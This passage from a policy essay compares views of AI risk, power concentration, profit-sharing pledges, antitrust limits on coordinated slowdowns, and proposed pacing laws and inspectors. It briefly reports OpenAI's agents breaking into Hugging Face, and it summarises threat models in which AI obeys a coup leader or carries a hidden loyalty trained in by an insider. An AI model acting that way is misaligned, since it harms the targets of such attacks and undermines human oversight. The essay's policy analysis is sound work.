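The two results may both be right. The Danish average could hide losses in a small group, and a study of people with jobs can miss young people whom nobody hired. The Danish study also ended before companies had capable AI agents. The American gap could have other causes, such as the rise in interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring, which came at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which controls for shocks that affect a whole company, but not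 for a decision to hire fewer junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI is the cause, experienced workers may be gaining from it while beginners lose their chance to become experienced, and total employment could look normal for years.

### Power without cooperation

Most analysts who treat AI as ordinary commercial competition see monopoly as the worst outcome, and governments have broken up monopolies before. The alignment view adds the more serious possibility that whoever controls very capable AI might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

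Better alignment would make an accidental takeover by AI less likely, but it could make a deliberate takeover by people easier. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems running an army would not refuse such an order if they were aligned with the coup's leader in the narrow sense of doing what the leader wanted.

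Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with loyal AI. Someone inside a company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government later uses. A small group could also keep the most powerful AI abilities for itself, which would be easier if AI research sped up and one developer moved far ahead.

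In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho raises a similar worry about who will control the people who control AI. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then absorb much of the economy and become partners of the security services. They could punish a foreign country by cutting off its AI, which would stop its economy much as a national strike does. Once elites no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. He regards all this as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be terrible if it happened.

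Carvalho notes that economic concentration depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading AI companies, but the loss of democratic institutions does not. If half a dozen companies sold equally good models at cost, none could charge monopoly prices, but employers and governments could still replace people with those models. Satya Nadella's warning that concentrated gains would be politically unacceptable holds only while ordinary people have political power. When pay in industrial Britain lagged behind output for decades, workers still had some power because they could stop the factories.

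Governments are still stronger than AI companies in 2026. Anthropic had to comply when a US directive took Fable 5 off the market. The more immediate danger may therefore be a government that uses AI against its own citizens. Competition among several developers in more than one country also makes it harder for any one group to gain a decisive lead.

Control within AI companies is already concentrated. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and that a trust elects four of its seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so investors who want quick profits can't overturn a decision to delay a dangerous model. But millions of people could own part of Anthropic and still have no say in what it does with its AI.

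### Promises to share the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any profit that is very large compared with the world economy. In an illustrative version, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

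"The Windfall Clause" proposes that AI companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Under its sample schedule, with world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, a company that earned $100 billion in a year would owe nothing, while one that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion. Today's companies might agree because none of them expects to make that much. If a company gave itself a 1 in 1,000 chance of the larger profit, the promise would have an expected cost of about $250 million a year, in return for goodwill now. A company that already knew it had won would have far more to lose by signing.

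The same incentive makes the promise hard to enforce. Courts can hold an ordinary company to a contract, but a company with trillions in profits and the best AI might rewrite the contract, move its profits or put pressure on the government. A company can also drop its promise much earlier, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. That gave the non-profit more in ordinary circumstances but much less if OpenAI earned the extreme profits the cap was meant for.

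Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Unlike the Windfall Clause, these plans don't depend on extreme profits, so charities could benefit sooner.

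Neither arrangement shares control. The founders hold their voting majority through a single special share, so they can give away their other shares without weakening it. If AI removed the need for human work, people living on such payments would depend on the donors, much as recipients of a basic income would depend on the state.

The table shows who could expect to win and lose if each position's account of AI proved right.

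| Position | Expected winners | Expected losers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is ordinary commercial competition | Consumers, and companies that own scarce chips, data or customer relationships | Investors who pay too much for model developers, and businesses that adapt too slowly | A bubble, or a platform monopoly that keeps prices high |
| AI is a normal technology | Most people, over decades, if institutions adapt well | Workers whose tasks disappear, especially beginners, and poorly defended schools and hospitals | Institutions that adapt badly, so that a few people keep the gains and accidents spread |
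| AI is an alignment problem without precedent | Potentially everyone if people keep control, but perhaps only the few who give the orders | Everyone if people lose control | A permanent takeover by AI, or by a small group that commands it |
| Markets and institutions are what must be aligned | Owners of AI and other capital | People who live on wages, and countries that depend on foreign AI | People lose the economic and political leverage that protects their interests |

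## Which rules each view calls for, and where they conflict

A government that fears monopoly wants AI companies to compete harder, while one that fears losing control of AI may want them to slow down together. These views conflict because American and European competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown. People who disagree about AI could still agree on many other laws.

### What each view asks of governments

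If AI is ordinary commercial competition, governments already have most of the laws they need. Competition law can stop a company from buying up rivals or locking in customers. Consumer law punishes false claims, and liability law makes a company pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took this position in September 2026. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes her as saying "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

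People who see AI as a normal technology also want public spending on resilience and reform of slow institutions. Those who see an alignment problem want outsiders to test models during development and an authority to have the power to stop a training run or a release. Those who want to align markets and institutions would tax the owners of AI, share the proceeds and let voters decide how far automation should go. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines the last two views. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

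Several measures appeal to more than one camp:

| Measure | Why different camps support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Buyers learn which products fail, and researchers learn how AI misbehaves | Companies have to notice and admit the incident |
| Independent audits | Customers can compare products, and the public can check safety claims | Auditors may depend on the companies they inspect |
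| Liability for careless harm | Companies pay for damage that prices would otherwise leave out | No company can pay for a global disaster |
| Public money for defences | Hospitals and power grids become safer, wherever an attack comes from | Many agencies have to cooperate |

Audits become more divisive when a company needs the auditor's approval before it can sell. In August David Sacks called such a requirement "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues and that China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His objection applies to licensing, but an auditor who only publishes findings doesn't hold up a release.

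### When an intervention is extraordinary

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a test for such powers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists three features of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It is precautionary, so it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
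3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

An intervention doesn't need every feature to be extraordinary, but the more features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary pre-release tests low on the scale and call chip export controls modest. They worry more about a licensing system in which officials decide which models companies may release and what researchers may publish.

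Kapoor and Narayanan offer the US government's past restrictions on encryption as a warning. The government once limited exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed these limits, and encryption now protects online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted wider government powers, as when terrorists' use of dynamite led to more FBI surveillance.

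They argue against nonproliferation by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, as Makrehchi also noted, and anyone can download models only months behind the best. A government that wanted more than a few months' delay would have to control both open models and access to commercial ones. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat those controls.

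Resilience means strengthening many defences so that no single failure is decisive. Kapoor and Narayanan want skilled testers, helped by AI, to look for flaws in hospitals and power grids as they already do at technology companies. To guard against biological attacks, they also want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials.

Those biological measures are a form of nonproliferation because they limit who can obtain something dangerous, so the disagreement is about where to put the controls. Controls on DNA don't restrict AI companies, and they also work against attackers who never use AI, but they don't address an AI system that causes harm without biological material.

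The second feature of the test also suits misuse better than loss of control. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, banning the model restricts a company for someone else's crime. But no outside criminal was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two months after Kapoor and Narayanan wrote. A rule for how OpenAI tests its agents would restrict the company responsible and respond to a demonstrated harm, so Kapoor and Narayanan's test would treat the rule as fairly ordinary.

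### Harms that allow no second attempt

Resilience works well when people can recover from an attack and repair what failed. Suppose four independent defences each stop half of all attacks. Only about 6 per cent of attacks get past all four, which would be a great success against credit card fraud. But the chance that at least one of 20 attacks gets through is 72 per cent. If a single success could start an engineered pandemic, or let an AI system take permanent control, those defences would not be enough.

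This is the main reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, and it follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. It also has a basis in economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice can't be undone and better information is on the way, putting off that choice has extra value. For example, people can wait to flood a valley for a reservoir, but they can't easily restore the valley once it is flooded.

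Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that government powers are hard to undo too. They expect each new dual-use technology to bring new demands for control, so that a measure against one danger permanently expands the state. That is a serious harm, but the encryption rules were eventually reversed, whereas extinction is irreversible. Their better answer is that a few months of delay help only if somebody uses the time. Nonproliferation can allow time for repairs, as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos did, but hospitals still have to install them.

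Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* starts from the same concern about permanent harm but tries to limit the damage from being wrong. Its first criterion is that rules should apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Consumer law would therefore still cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, while special rules would apply to research that could produce uncontrolled self-improvement.

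### A slowdown agreement under American law

American law can treat an agreement between AI companies to train or release fewer models like an agreement between bakeries to bake less bread, which would raise prices and hurt customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. But they treat price-fixing and simple agreements to limit output as illegal per se, whatever the parties' reasons.

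Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

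| Form of pause | Risk under section 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because rivals have agreed on nothing | Competitors may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Uncertain | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | A court may refuse to hear the safety argument |
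| A law requires the pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

An effective agreement between companies needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court, but a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have little reason to honour it.

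Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In the 1970s an association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The judges thought Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

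AI companies have a better argument than the engineers did, because an escaped AI system could harm people who never dealt with its maker, whereas a client could choose a more careful engineer. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, particularly if a failed safety test triggered the pause and outsiders monitored it. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, in which a successful plaintiff can claim three times its losses. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government promises not to.

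The terms of the agreement matter too. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by an American law firm, contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally but does much less to stop a race, because every company can still hurry.

### The same agreement in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". An agreement among AI developers to pause development would closely fit that description. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. A pause would also involve rivals agreeing on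 how far to develop their products, although AI developers would claim to be holding back a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers held back a safer one.

European law, by contrast, has a written exception. It applies only if the companies prove that their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

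Makers of washing machines agreed in 1997 to stop making and importing their least efficient models, and in 1999 the Commission decided that the agreement met these conditions. It accepted that customers would save on electricity and that society would gain from less pollution, and it estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority came to the opposite view of a plan by power companies to close five old coal-fired stations. It concluded that the extra amount customers would pay for electricity was greater than the value of the environmental gains.

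A pause in AI development would meet some of the conditions more easily than others. Customers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, but the companies would have to show that the danger was real, that the pause would reduce it, and that audits or better security could not achieve as much. If every leading developer took part, competition on new abilities would stop for a time, though competition on price and service could continue. A short pause that starts after a failed test and ends once the problem is fixed therefore has a much better chance of meeting the conditions than an open-ended agreement to go slowly.

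Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield published the first detailed study of this problem in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021, focusing on EU law. They examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers, such as sharing unusually large profits or helping a rival that was close to a breakthrough instead of racing it. They warned that careless versions could break competition law and suggested ways to reduce the risk. Helping a rival is an especially hard case because it removes a competitor just when competition matters most to customers.

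### What American enforcers have said

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that he suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

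The Department of Justice, which also enforces the Sherman Act, has been more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, who ran the division in April, had also said he was open to "creative solutions" but stressed the need to stop unlawful collaboration.

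Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. The policy would help a developer that found a way around another's safeguards and wanted to warn it, but it would not clearly cover a promise to delay new models, because that promise concerns output. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies need no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety. This is probably true of sharing warnings, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether companies could agree to slow down together.

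Companies have had little official advice. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In March Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Such a promise would guide officials and might persuade courts, but it would not bind private plaintiffs.

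In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One wanted ordinary regulation instead, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Another objected to letting officials weigh lost competition against safety, because other industries could then ask them to consider whatever social goal was popular at the time.

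Critics on both left and right distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slower development would protect established companies from newcomers and open models. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

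These suspicions have an economic basis even if the danger is real. New models push down the price of old ones, so a pause could let every developer charge more for what it already sells. A government that allowed a pause could forbid price rises during it, which would remove much of the commercial benefit. The companies could not safely agree among themselves to hold prices down, because that would be price fixing.

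### From an employees' letter to a draft law

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two companies' positions moved closer after the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Because the statement asked only for preparations, people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum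 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, though both would gain from cooperating.

Amodei went further in his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democracies negotiate with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that the companies' agreement might need "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

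The second part, published on November 30, set out principles for a law that would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them in similar terms:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and report serious incidents.
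- **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent inspectors get access much like that of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
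- **Safety thresholds.** Regulators can stop a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards.

A binding law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. The second essay's approach therefore raises fewer legal problems than the waivers in the first. Companies would also have less control over the terms, which weakens the charge that they want a cartel, although they would still lobby over the details.

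Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted the law mainly for protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. But Amodei proposed no specific thresholds, and the law's effect depends on where regulators would set them.

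Anthropic has adopted some measures on its own. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January or later and assigned more staff to safety. Its version of the speed limit is a 14-day wait that applies only to research on making the next generation of models more capable, so safety and security work can continue. The law Amodei proposes has a similar exception but would require a wait four to six times as long. Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures experiments, so the company can drop them.

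Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His position falls between those of Casar, who wants a ban, and Sacks, who wants no approval agency. This middle position is also hard to extend abroad. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express objects that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes.

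### Inspectors inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check such a limit. In September Amodei promised them desks, entry badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They would be free to publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. OpenAI made a matching commitment.

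Bank supervision is the model for this arrangement. American regulators keep staff inside the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question employees. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, an AI company that invites inspectors can withdraw the invitation.

Progress has been incomplete. thezvi claims that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, because they want to protect trade secrets. Paul Christiano similarly complains that METR's researchers could not publish what they found at Anthropic. Some limits are reasonable, since a careless report could help a rival or a hacker. But the public can't tell whether a deletion was justified or just convenient for the company unless a third party reviews the report both with and without the deleted material.

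How evaluators are paid is another difficulty. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal from Anthropic that includes a risk report at least every six months. Large developers would hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates and assigns evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient. If a regulator assigned the evaluators and collected their fees from the industry, evaluators wouldn't lose money by writing a harsh report.

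### What governments have done

The US directive that took Fable 5 off the market in June treated AI as an urgent danger. It came three days after the launch, too quickly for new legislation or ordinary rule-making, and it restricted Anthropic rather than anyone who might misuse the model. It therefore appears to have at least two features of an extraordinary intervention. But the model returned on July 1, so the directive worked more like a short delay than a lasting nonproliferation policy.

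The White House accord of September 29 uses the language of the alignment view but the methods of the commercial view. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, called it an accord on "super intelligence". But its measures are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which are the usual tools for preventing accounting fraud, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so in practice it relies on companies' concern for their reputations, as supporters of the commercial view would recommend.

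A day later, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The FTC's main powers cover unfair competition and unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so its inquiry rests on the assumption that ordinary commercial law can deal with AI. That law can be used against a company that lies about its safeguards, but it is much less useful against one that honestly describes a terrible risk, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

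The EU's AI Act combines two approaches. Most of it is product regulation for a normal technology, with stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. A separate part requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control under the code of practice that explains these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives hospitals and employers more time to adapt, which is broadly in line with the normal-technology view.

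American states have also drawn on both views. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Both laws are based on the idea that a model could be dangerous enough to need special rules, but they rely on disclosure rather than approval before release. In the same autumn as SB 53, California passed SB 243, a consumer-protection law for companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured users sue.

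The value of disclosure rules depends on the documents companies produce. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its own decisions. A company may have good reasons to promise more voluntarily than it accepts as a legal duty, but regulators can enforce only the legal duty.

### The cost of choosing the wrong view

Drug regulators have made both kinds of mistake, allowing harmful products and holding back useful ones. Around 1960 many countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an official at its drug regulator, refused to approve it without better evidence. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half.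 The harm from delaying a good drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a bad one, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the good drug had arrived sooner.

Treating AI as an alignment problem when it is an ordinary product would also do harm that is easy to miss. Useful services would arrive later, and a few approved companies could face less competition. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. The opposite mistake would leave governments without inspectors, legal powers or tested safeguards when they needed them, and by then it might be too late to correct the mistake.

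Whether the larger possible loss justifies a restriction depends on how likely the loss is, how well the restriction works and what it costs. A restriction is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without it, *r* is the share of cases in which it would prevent the catastrophe, *L* is what the catastrophe would cost and *C* is what the restriction costs. If *C* is $600 billion and *L* is $120 trillion, about one year of world output, a restriction that works half the time is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1 per cent, but for one that works one time in 20, *p* has to exceed 10 per cent.

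People who argue only about *p* therefore overlook the disagreement about *r*. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that catastrophe is likely, and they also think nonproliferation has a low *r* because restricted abilities spread within months. A badly designed rule could even have a negative *r*, for instance if it stopped careful developers while careless ones continued. A supporter of restraint accepts this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writing that the drawbacks of a particular restriction can outweigh its benefits even while considerable danger remains.

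Conditional rules can reduce the harm if either view turns out to be wrong. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and at what level. A company that passed that level would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI through the economy. Until then, it could carry on as before. People who expect AI to stay normal should see such a rule as a small burden, because they expect it never to apply.

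The measurements would have to be reliable, though, and today the companies make most of them. Legislators would also have to act before AI reaches a dangerous threshold, or their law may take effect several generations of models too late. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time.
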